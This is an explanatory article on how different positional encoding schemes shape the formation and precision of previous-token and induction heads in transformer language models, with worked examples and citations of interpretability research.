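# How positional encoding affects the formation of previous-token and induction heads

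## How an induction circuit works and where it needs position

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in a transformer that together continue patterns that have already appeared once in the text. If an article mentions "Nadia Okafor" and "Nadia" appears again two pages later, the circuit raises the probability the model assigns to "Okafor" as the next word, even if the two words never appeared together in the training data. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) described the circuit in two-layer models, and later work found it in far larger ones.

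One of the two heads, the previous-token head, fetches the token immediately before each token. This requires information about order, which attention by itself almost entirely ignores. Designers therefore usually add a positional encoding, which explicitly supplies information about each token's position. Several kinds are in use, and some models have none. The choice affects whether a head can single out the previous token, how early in training such a head forms, and how far into a long text it keeps working.

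### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Only attention heads move information between positions, because the rest of the transformer processes each position separately.

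A head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ give a match score, the attention logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

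$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps $o_i$ back into the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what information moves. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable circuits.

The condition $n \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models train on all the next-token predictions in a sequence at once, so without the mask they could copy each answer from the following position.

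Because attention uses a softmax, focusing sharply on one key takes a larger logit lead in longer sequences. If the other $i-1$ keys have equal logits, a key needs a lead of $\ln(9(i-1))$ to get 90% of the weight, which is about 4.4 at the tenth token and 9.1 at the thousandth.

### The circuit on one short sequence

Take the sequence A B C A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. If the pattern holds, B comes next.

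In an earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. At B, it writes a record that the previous token was A. It also writes a record of B at C, and a record of C at the second A. These records occupy a different part of the residual stream from the tokens' own embeddings, so position 2 now encodes both that its token is B and that A came before it.

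In a later layer, the induction head builds its query at the second A from that token's own identity and builds its keys from the records.

| Position | Token | Record written by the previous-token head | Match with the query "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | predecessor was A | yes |
| 3 | C | predecessor was B | no |
| 4 | A | predecessor was C | no |

Only position 2 matches, so most of the weight goes there. The value at position 2 carries B's identity, and the output matrix turns it into a higher score for B as the next token. The head attends to the position after the first A, rather than to the first A itself, because the keys are shifted by one position, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the central trick. When there was no earlier copy of the current token, the heads they studied put their weight on the BOS token, a special token at the start of the sequence,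 and contributed almost nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because a head computes each logit only from the vectors at two positions. For the logit between the second A and B to depend on the token before B, an earlier head must have written that token into B's vector. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer and two-layer models on synthetic text in which each trigger character was followed by the same character throughout a sequence, but by a new one in the next sequence. After a trigger's first occurrence, a two-layer model predicted the following character with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

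Small trained models come close to the textbook version. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions, then rewrote its weights so that each row and column stood for one token or position. In the first layer, the dominant entries formed a line linking each position to the one before it. In the second layer, the dominant line linked each token to the copy of itself that the first layer had retrieved. The team then trained a simplified architecture in which three numbers accounted for the whole circuit by setting the strength of the link to the previous position, the token match and the output.

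The circuit is messier in models trained on real text, mostly in its second step. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on two-layer models by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and his colleagues. They replaced the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token, which avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. An equally idealized induction head avoided only about 65%, and another 10% once it could also match on two tokens in a row.

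Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the simple account more strictly in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They kept only the connections that the account requires and fed unrelated text through all the others. On their scale, 0% means an account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The simple account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when they allowed for first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and to 55.2% when the match could span three recent tokens. It reached 73.5% when they included a behavior they named parroting, in which one of the induction heads promotes any earlier token that tends to recur, whatever came before it.

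### Where position comes in

The first step depends entirely on order. Suppose a first-layer head receives only token embeddings, with no positional information. In the sequences A X B and X A B, the final B has the same query and attends over the same three keys and values, so the weighted sum is identical. The head therefore cannot record whether A or X came just before B. The causal mask doesn't help, because B can attend to both A and X in either sequence. A previous-token head needs some mechanism that raises the logit at offset 1 (one token back) above the logits at every other offset, whatever the tokens are.

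The second step matches content and should not depend on distance. The query "A" should match the key "my predecessor was A" whether the earlier copy of A is five tokens back or five thousand. An encoding that acts on attention logits in every layer helps the previous-token head, but it also affects the induction head in a later layer, where the ideal circuit does not need it.

An induction circuit can work in at least one other way, which uses position in both steps. In GPT-2, which adds position vectors at its input, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of what they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position vector to the second. The induction head then shifts that vector forward by one place and attends to the resulting position. This only works if position vectors are in the residual stream, so models that apply position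 only to queries and keys cannot use it.

### Two scores and their blind spots

Researchers usually identify both kinds of head from their attention weights. The previous-token score of a head is its average weight at offset 1 over a sequence of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

Olsson and colleagues compute the previous-token score on ordinary text from the training distribution. For the induction score, which they call the prefix-matching score, they draw a block of random tokens and repeat it. If the block has $P$ tokens, the previous copy of the token at position $i$ is at $i-P$, and the token after that copy is at $i-P+1$. The score averages the weights $a_{i,\,i-P+1}$ over the repeated part. On a grid of attention weights with one row per query and one column per key, the previous-token score is the mean along the diagonal one step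 off the main diagonal, and the induction score is the mean along the diagonal $P-1$ steps off. Random tokens matter because, on normal prose, a head could attend to a plausible next word without using the repetition.

Papers compute the score differently. Olsson and colleagues use a sequence of 25 random tokens that appears four times after a start token, and average across all earlier repeats. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) takes the mean over 1,000 random sequences and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses sequences of 50 random tokens and reports that about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and that some reach 0.98. The number of induction heads counted in a model depends on the chosen threshold, since the scores form a continuum.

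Both scores measure attention, not what the head then does. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that it raises the probability of the token it attends to. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, and on ordinary text it helped to translate between English, French and German. A test on random tokens reveals neither translation nor parroting. Without a start token, the test can also give abnormally low scores to some heads that do match prefixes in real text.

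For positional encoding, the averaging is the bigger problem. A head that puts half its weight on the previous token everywhere gets a previous-token score of 0.5, but so does a head that works perfectly in the first half of the context and fails in the second. The effect of distance is just as easy to miss. The test of Olsson and colleagues runs to 101 tokens, in models with a context window of 8,192, so a high induction score doesn't show whether the head still works when the earlier copy is thousands of tokens back. Claims about long sequences need scores broken down by position and distance.

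### The abrupt appearance of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appear suddenly. They also tracked in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it climbed to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, both in two-layer models and in one with 13 billion parameters. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the training curve showed a visible bump. The paper calls this event a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

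Two things happening together proves little about cause, so the team also intervened. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, in-context learning almost disappeared. They also built the step back into the architecture with "smeared keys", which blend each key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. With this change, in-context learning emerged even in one-layer models, and it emerged sooner than usual in two-layer models. This is good evidence that the need for access to the previous token normally delays the circuit's formation. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the team ran no ablations on them and other combinations of heads may form during the same period of training and also contribute to in-context learning.

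The study's models used a mechanism similar to one that applies position vectors only to queries and keys, and did not put positional information into the residual stream. The study documents the phase change thoroughly with this mechanism, but does not show how another encoding would affect it.

### Five ways to supply position, or not

**Learned absolute vectors.** The model keeps a table with one trainable vector $p_i$ for each position up to the training length, the longest sequence in training. It adds the vector to the embedding $e(z_i)$ of the token $z_i$ before the first layer:

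$$x_i = e(z_i) + p_i$$

Attention then works as before, and every later layer can read the position from the residual stream to the extent that earlier layers have left it intact.

**Sinusoidal absolute vectors.** The addition is the same, but a formula fixes the vectors in advance. Vaswani and colleagues proposed it in the original transformer paper of 2017, and the survey *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces the sine half. With $D$ entries in the embedding, the entries of $p_i$ come in pairs:

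$$p_{i,2r} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2r/D}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2r+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2r/D}}\right)$$

The first pair completes a cycle in about six tokens, and the last in tens of thousands. Elhage and colleagues used a variant in their small models, adding sinusoidal vectors just before the query and key matrices so that neither the values nor the residual stream contained them.

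**Rotary encoding (RoPE).** Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced a method that adds nothing to the embeddings. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $r$ of the query at position $i$ turns by $i\theta_r$, and pair $r$ of the key at position $j$ by $j\theta_r$. If $R_i$ stands for all the rotations at position $i$, then

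$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A dot product depends on the angle between two vectors, so only the difference between the two rotations survives. Written out for a single pair, in a real-valued version of the formula in *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021), the contribution to the dot product is

$$\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert \cos\big((i-j)\theta_r + \varphi\big)$$

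where $\varphi$ is the angle from the key to the query before rotation. The positions $i$ and $j$ enter only through the offset $i-j$. The usual speeds are $\theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d}$, with $r$ counting from zero, so some pairs turn by a full radian per token and others barely move. The model applies the rotations in every attention layer and leaves the values alone.

**A linear distance penalty (ALiBi).** Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, also leave the embeddings untouched. They subtract from each logit an amount that grows in a straight line with distance:

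$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has its own slope $m$, fixed before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, ..., 1/256. With $n$ heads, they start at $2^{-8/n}$ and shrink by the same factor from one head to the next. In the steepest of eight heads, the penalty is 0.5 for the previous token and 5 for a token ten places back. In the gentlest, the penalties are about 0.004 and 0.04.

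**No positional encoding (NoPE).** The model uses plain embeddings and the plain logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Only the causal mask distinguishes one position from another, through the number of tokens that each may attend to.

How a previous-token head finds the preceding token depends on the positional encoding. With absolute position vectors, the head must match each position to the one before it. RoPE allows an attention logit that peaks at an offset of 1, while ALiBi lowers the logits of tokens more the farther back they are. With NoPE, the model has to infer token order from the causal mask.

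### What the supporters of each option disagree about

Each of the five has its defenders, and they part ways on four questions.

1. *What can the model represent?* This asks whether any setting of the weights, in a given number of layers, would focus a head on the previous token at every position. A construction on paper can settle it, but cannot show that training will ever arrive at those weights.

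2. *Which positions does training reach?* In the network that Muşat and colleagues took apart, the first layer's rule consisted of 31 separate links, one for each position that has a predecessor. Under a relative encoding, in which attention depends on distance, the rule for offset 1 can be the same everywhere. The dispute is over how much that difference costs late in the sequence.

3. *How fast does the circuit form?* Muşat and colleagues prove that in their simplified model the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so delays that look minor on short sequences could become serious on long ones. Supporters of explicit encodings expect a ready-made signal for offset 1 to shorten the wait.

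4. *Does it work at long or unseen lengths?* The two steps can fail separately here. Beyond the training length, the previous-token head has to find offset 1 from positions that never occurred in training. The induction head has to match content across distances that never occurred either, and with many more keys competing for the same total weight.

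## The case for absolute position vectors

The first induction heads were found in models that used absolute position vectors, so such vectors are enough for the circuit to form. GPT-2, which adds a learned vector at the input for each of its 1,024 positions, also has induction heads. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reports applying their test to public models. He found that one head in GPT-2 XL, the largest version, attends from virtually every token of a repeated paragraph to the token that followed it the first time. How much this proves depends on how those models received position information and how much they had to learn from it during training.

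### How the first models received position

The original papers support the argument less directly than they appear to. Elhage and colleagues supplied position only to queries and keys, and Olsson and colleagues used a similar mechanism. Both resemble position-infused attention, which *Shortformer* (2020) introduced so that a model could reuse a layer's output when the text window moves. This reuse works because the output contains no explicit position.

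For a previous-token head in the first layer, this makes little difference. Whether the model adds $p_i$ at the input or just before the queries and keys, the logit is the same. With $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $M$ for the product of the transposed query matrix and the key matrix, it has four parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j\right)$$

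Only the last part compares two positions. The head attends to the previous token if, for every $i$, that part peaks at $j = i-1$ by enough to outweigh the other three. In GPT-2 small, token and position vectors are roughly orthogonal, according to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, so a matrix can act on one kind and have little effect on the other.

The two methods differ more in later layers. Position-infused attention supplies the vectors afresh at every layer, while a later layer of GPT-2 gets only the position information that earlier layers have left in the residual stream. The discovery of induction heads therefore shows that absolute vectors are enough for these heads to form when the vectors are added to queries and keys at every layer. The evidence that adding them at the input is also enough comes from GPT-2 and from small models trained on synthetic text.

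### A separate link for each position

Bietti and colleagues give an explicit recipe for a previous-token head with absolute vectors. In their simplified two-layer model, they freeze the token and position vectors at random values and set the query matrix to the identity. A single matrix $W$ then determines the first layer's logits, which are $x_i^\top W x_j$ without the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$. The recipe is

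$$W = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

Each term links one position to the one before it. Putting two position vectors into the formula gives

$$p_i^\top W p_j = \sum_{t=2}^{T} (p_i \cdot p_t)(p_{t-1} \cdot p_j)$$

High-dimensional random vectors, suitably scaled, have a length close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The first factor is therefore close to 1 only when $t = i$, and the second only when $t-1 = j$. The sum is about 1 if $j = i-1$ and about 0 otherwise.

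A logit lead of 1 is far too small for a long sequence, but multiplying $W$ by a constant sharpens the pattern. The constant has to be about 7.7 to put 90% of the weight on the previous token at position 256, even if all the competing logits are exactly zero. In practice they are not quite zero, because the main experiments used 128-dimensional vectors for 256 positions, and 256 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 128 dimensions. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.09, so the links interfere slightly.

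The drawback of this scheme is that the links are independent. If the term for $t = 200$ is missing, nothing makes the head favor position 199 from position 200, even if it works well at positions 2 to 199. The matrix also has no term for position $T+1$, which has no vector in the table.

Bietti and colleagues show that training can form these links. In an idealized setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps are enough to build the whole circuit. The first step trains the induction head's output matrix, the second its key matrix, and the third the previous-token head's $W$. Before the third step, first-layer attention is nearly uniform, so the vector at each position contains a weak average of all tokens up to that point. Suppose B follows A. The induction head already responds to A's small contribution to the average at B's position, so the loss falls if B's position attends more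 to A's position and less to the others. The third step therefore adds the product of those two position vectors to $W$.

Each sequence therefore strengthens the link only at the positions where its own A and B occur. In the experiments, accuracy eventually became nearly perfect, although the links for the first 64 positions formed in $W$ much faster than those for later positions.

### One rotation for every position

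Sinusoidal vectors remove the need for separate links. Take a single sine-cosine pair that turns by an angle $\omega$ per token:

$$p_i = \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega i \\ \cos \omega i \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a difference give the vector one place back:

$$p_{i-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & -\sin\omega \\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix} p_i = R\,p_i$$

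The matrix $R$ is a rotation that does not depend on the position $i$. With $\omega = 1$, it maps the vector for position 5, (−0.96, 0.28), to the vector for position 4, (−0.76, −0.65). It also maps the vector for position 500, (−0.47, −0.88), to the vector for position 499, (0.49, −0.87).

If the head applies $R$ to the position part of its query, the positional part of the logit is

$$(R\,p_i)\cdot p_j = p_{i-1}\cdot p_j = \cos\big(\omega(i-j-1)\big)$$

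This equals 1, its maximum, at offset 1 for every $i$. A matrix that has learned the rotation from the first hundred positions therefore also works for the next thousand. Elhage and colleagues similarly explain in a note that the combined query-key matrix can select any relative offset by rotating the dimensions that contain the sinusoids. Their argument holds if the position vectors are sinusoidal by design or become so in training.

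One pair is not enough, because a cosine repeats. With $\omega = 1$, the token seven places back scores nearly as high as the previous one, and the token 45 places back is practically tied with it. A slower pair separates them:

| Offset | Pair with $\omega = 1$ | Pair with $\omega = 0.1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
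| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.69 |

Even with these two pairs, the token at offset 64 nearly ties with the previous token, so a head needs several speeds. It also needs to scale up the sums. Multiplying them by ten gives the previous token about 100 times the weight of either neighbor, but only about nine times the weight of the token at offset 7.

In the table, the current token and the token two back have equal scores, so an imperfect head's misplaced attention should go to both. Elhage and colleagues describe this pattern in their two-layer model, where the first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two back.

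### What training does with a learned table

The learned position vectors in GPT-2 small form a helix when plotted along their three main directions of variation, though training could have left them unrelated to one another, like the frozen vectors of Bietti and colleagues. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports a helix in a much smaller model included in the TransformerLens library. A step back along a helix is nearly the same movement everywhere, so one matrix can represent it for most positions.

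Each head in GPT-2 small also has queries and keys of only 64 entries, which limits $M$ to rank 64. A matrix of that rank cannot store 1,023 fully independent links. It can only approximate them, and the approximated links interfere with each other.

Absolute position vectors can produce attention patterns that have nearly the same shape at every position. *Positional kernels of attention heads* splits each key in GPT-2 small into a part that depends only on position and a remainder that depends on content. Applying the softmax to the positional part alone shows where a head would attend if content did not matter. For the local heads in the first layer, this pattern keeps much the same shape as the query moves along the text. A separate analysis supports this, finding that three of the twelve first-layer heads attend mostly to the last five tokens, in a pattern that barely changes with the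 query's position.

So separate links are needed only when the position vectors are unrelated, and learned absolute vectors can largely avoid that need. But each vector still has to be learned individually, and some may not land on the helix. In the small model, the vector for the last position (1,023, counting from zero) lies near the center of the plot, well away from the others, perhaps because no token follows it and so no head has to find it as a predecessor. The vector for position 0 is also unusual because its dot products with its neighbors are negative, while those between other nearby vectors are positive.

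### Position alone picks out the predecessor, except at the start

The same small model has a clear previous-token head, L0H3 (layer 0, head 3, counting from zero). *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* analyzes this head by running the model on random tokens with position vectors only, with token embeddings only, and with both.

With position vectors only, a query at position 8 gives its highest logit to position 7, followed by positions 8 and 6 with about equal logits, as expected from the cosines. After the softmax, nearly all the weight is on position 7. With token embeddings only, all the weight goes to the BOS token at position 0. With both, the head splits most of its weight between positions 0 and 7, and positions 6 and 8 receive about 0.07 each. The head therefore selects the previous token through the position vectors, while the token embeddings shift some weight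 to BOS and make the selection less sharp.

A neighboring head shows that offset 1 is not special. When its attention is computed from position vectors alone, it puts about 0.59 of its weight on the token two back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three back.

The exception is position 1, where L0H3 cannot attend to position 0 using position vectors alone. Adding token embeddings restores a normal-looking attention pattern, but the induction circuit still fails for this pair. When A and B are at positions 1 and 2, after a BOS token, the model gives B an average probability of 0.055 when A next appears. When A is at position 0 instead, the probability falls to 0.0000072.

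The likely cause is training with a BOS token at the start of every sequence, which would mean that position 0 never held an ordinary token worth recording. The failure may also lie in the values or in the induction head, since the attention looks normal once the token embeddings are restored. Either way, the circuit works everywhere except at a position it wasn't trained to handle, as we would expect if it relied on a lookup table of position vectors.

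### GPT-2's sharpest previous-token head

Of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 69 attend most, on average, to the previous token. Most of these also give substantial weight to other tokens. L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much weight as all other tokens combined, whereas for L4H11 the ratio is about a hundred. If any head in the model looks up position vectors precisely, it should be L4H11.

But L4H11 barely depends on precise position vectors. Replacing the vectors of every ten neighboring positions with their average leaves its attention pattern almost unchanged. The model's output hardly changes either, and starts to break down only with groups of 50 to 100 positions. A direct lookup of the previous position would fail, because nothing in the input vectors distinguishes the previous token from the rest of its group.

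The missing precision comes from earlier layers. Some early heads spread their attention almost evenly over the tokens so far, which adds a running average to the residual stream. Because of the causal mask, that average covers one more token at each step, so it keeps changing even where the input vectors repeat. This produces a second helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but with a different shape. Blocking every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's attention pattern, even though the position vectors are intact.

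Heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 read this second helix in an indirect way. The obvious method is to give the highest logit to the point on the curve where the previous token lies. But a curve is flat at its peak, so the neighbors score almost as high. For a slow pair with $\omega = 0.01$, the lead over either neighbor is $1 - \cos 0.01$, or 0.00005. These heads instead use the direction along the curve, in which the logit rises steadily with position. For the same pair, this corresponds to

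$$\sin\big(\omega(j-i)\big)$$

which changes by 0.01 per token, about 200 times as much. Stray signals from token embeddings are then far less likely to reverse the order.

The logit rises steadily with position, and the mask removes every token after the current one, so the current token would have the highest logit. But the heads also lower the logit of any token that matches the current token, which rules out the current token itself. The previous token then has the highest logit.

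L4H11 combines the output of at least six such heads. Its own logits are raised at offset 1, whereas the earlier heads' logits are only lowered at offset 0. Averaging the second helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head, but doing the same just before L4H11 has little effect because the earlier heads have already identified the previous token.

This method works less well when two adjacent tokens are identical. The penalty on matching tokens then applies to the previous token as well as the current one, so L4H11 has difficulty attending to the previous token. Repeated tokens would not affect a head that relied on position alone.

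L4H11 feeds the copying circuit. In one prompt, GPT-2 repeats a string in which "turtle" follows "ninja", and predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. Redirecting L4H11 so that it records "ninja" as the predecessor of "pirate", and doubling its output, makes "pirate" the top prediction at 65%, with "turtle" at 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, perhaps because later layers also use the looser heads. This result shows that the head can steer copying, but it comes from one prompt in one small model and doesn't establish how much copying usually depends on the head.

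GPT-2 provides mixed evidence for the argument about absolute vectors. It adds position vectors only at its input and still forms an extremely sharp previous-token head, but this takes five layers, and part of the positional information comes from the causal mask.

### Leaving position out of the second step

Absolute vectors have a further advantage in the induction head, which should match content at any distance. Because the position vector is a separate term added to the token embedding, a later head can give it no weight. Bietti and colleagues use a toy problem to illustrate how training achieves this. In it, a matrix must identify a token from the sum of its embedding and a random position vector. The average position vector is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the gradient. After one idealized gradient step, the matrix responds to the token and ignores its position.

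GPT-2 small behaves much as this predicts. According to the study of positional kernels, three of its known induction heads, all in layer 5, have nearly uniform positional patterns over 512 tokens, while local patterns are common in the layers just before. The study estimates the positional part of a key by averaging over about 500 samples of text, which by its own account is only a rule of thumb in later layers. Still, this is the contrast the circuit needs, and GPT-2 learned it without any built-in preference for nearby tokens.

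## The case for rotary encoding

With sinusoidal vectors, a single rotation can represent "one token back" at every position. But an attention head has to learn that rotation, and heads in later layers have to recover the position vectors from a residual stream that also contains other information. RoPE removes both requirements. It rotates queries and keys by preset angles in every attention layer, so a head only has to learn their directions before the rotation.

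### One vector and one step

Suppose every token produces the same key, a vector $\psi$. RoPE turns the key at position $j$ by $j$ steps, where one step is a turn of $\theta_r$ in pair $r$. Suppose every token also produces the same query, which is $\psi$ turned back by one step. RoPE turns the query at position $i$ forward by $i$ steps, which leaves it $i-1$ steps ahead of $\psi$. The key at position $i-1$ points in exactly that direction. If $\psi_r$ is the part of $\psi$ in pair $r$, the logit is

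$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_r \lVert\psi_r\rVert^2 \cos\big((i-j-1)\,\theta_r\big)$$

At offset 1 every cosine equals 1, so no other offset can score higher. No other offset can tie either, provided $\psi$ uses the fastest pair, which turns by one radian per token. A tie would require a nonzero whole number of radians to equal a whole number of full turns, which is impossible because $\pi$ is irrational. The rule is the same at every position.

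Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) give this construction in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, though they turn the key forward instead of the query back, with the same result. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that for any nonzero query and any offset, some key makes the logit peak at that offset. Their Theorem 5.3 shows that the peak can be arbitrarily sharp. For any small error $\epsilon$ and maximum length $N$, some RoPE head gives the previous token more than $1-\epsilon$ of its attention at every position up to $N$. In the proof, offset 1 has a higher logit than every other offset within $N$, and lengthening $\psi$ multiplies all these gaps by the same factor until the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one key. They also prove that a single head without positional encoding cannot attend to the previous token in this way.

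In the theorem, the length of $\psi$ is chosen after the maximum length, so the theorem doesn't show that a single head can stay sharp in texts of any length.

### Three speeds, worked through

Take a head with three pairs that turn by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 radians per token, and let $\psi$ have length 1 in each. Ignoring the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$, the logit at offset $\Delta$ is

$$\cos(\Delta-1) + \cos\big(0.1(\Delta-1)\big) + \cos\big(0.01(\Delta-1)\big)$$

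| Offset | Speed 1 | Speed 0.1 | Speed 0.01 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.54 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.54 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.79 |
| 629 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.95 |

Only the fastest pair separates the previous token from its neighbors. As with sinusoidal vectors, the middle pair rules out the token 45 positions back but not the one 64 positions back, where the two faster pairs together score only 0.01 below the maximum. The slow pair lowers the score for that token by another 0.19.

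Without scaling, a query attending to 100 keys, at offsets 0 to 99, gives the previous token only about 5% of its attention. Making both the query and the key about 3.2 times as long multiplies every logit by ten and raises this share to 76%. Multiplying the original logits by 30 raises it to 99.6%. With the logits multiplied by ten, the token at offset 64 gets 13% as much weight as the previous token, compared with 87% if the slow pair were removed.

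Three rotation speeds are not enough for a long text, because all three pairs nearly line up again at offset 629. Even with the logits multiplied by 30, the token at that offset gets about a fifth of the previous token's weight. Real heads have many more pairs, some of which rotate far more slowly.

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found a slow rotary pair that keeps a head in Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, from attending to distant tokens. The head attends to the current token and the two or so before it. This pair, the head's strongest, makes less than half a turn over the model's full context of 2,048 tokens. Over the first 50 tokens back, it lowers every logit by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. Farther back, it suppresses attention at the offsets where the faster pairs line up again. Without it,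 the head would also attend to tokens at those offsets.

### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, has 128 pairs of dimensions in each head, which rotate at speeds from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair's part of the queries and keys over ten quotations from Shakespeare. These lengths limit a pair's influence, because the pair can add at most their product to the dot product. In every layer, the slowest pairs were by far the longest. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern.

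Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of the fastest pairs. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, and head 8 attends to the previous token. The team found other self-attending heads in the last layer, which also had most of their length in the fast pairs, and reports that heavy use of these pairs was a remarkably consistent sign of a positional head. Llama 3.1 8B, whose slowest pairs turn far more slowly, also uses slow pairs more overall and has a self-attending head that relies on fast ones.

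Head 5, which attends to the current token, matches the construction more closely than head 8, which attends to the previous one. The logit is largest when the query and key line up perfectly, and it then equals the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d}$. On one short text, head 5 reached roughly 70% to 80% of this maximum for most tokens, whereas head 8 reached between 18% and 45%. Barbero and colleagues expected a gap, because head 8 has to learn a separate rotation for each pair of dimensions, while head 5 only has to make its queries and keys equal. The looser fit does little harm, since head 8's logit for the previous token was 10 to 30 higher than its logit for the current one.

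A head can also combine fast and slow pairs. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Its fast pairs select offset 1. One slow pair, which rotates about 0.0002 radians per token, raises the logit of BOS by about 1.6 and lowers the logits of other tokens by about 5.3. This pair makes only about a quarter of a turn over Gemma's 8,000-token context, so its effect stays fairly steady, but such slow rotations add up in longer texts.

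The pairs have the same roles in other models. In Phi-1, Jonasson found that the heads with the longest keys in the fastest pair tend to have an angle of about one radian between query and key, which is how far that pair turns per token, as the construction requires. In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) decomposed the strongest previous-token head in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B, using 1,024 tokens of ordinary text. For 98.5% of queries, the previous token got the most attention. The fastest pair set the peak, while the longest pairs barely turned and contributed almost the same amount at every offset.

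This evidence is all correlational, but Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) also ran an intervention in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They designed tasks that depend purely on position or purely on content, and could control how well a transformer performed by controlling which frequencies its heads could access.

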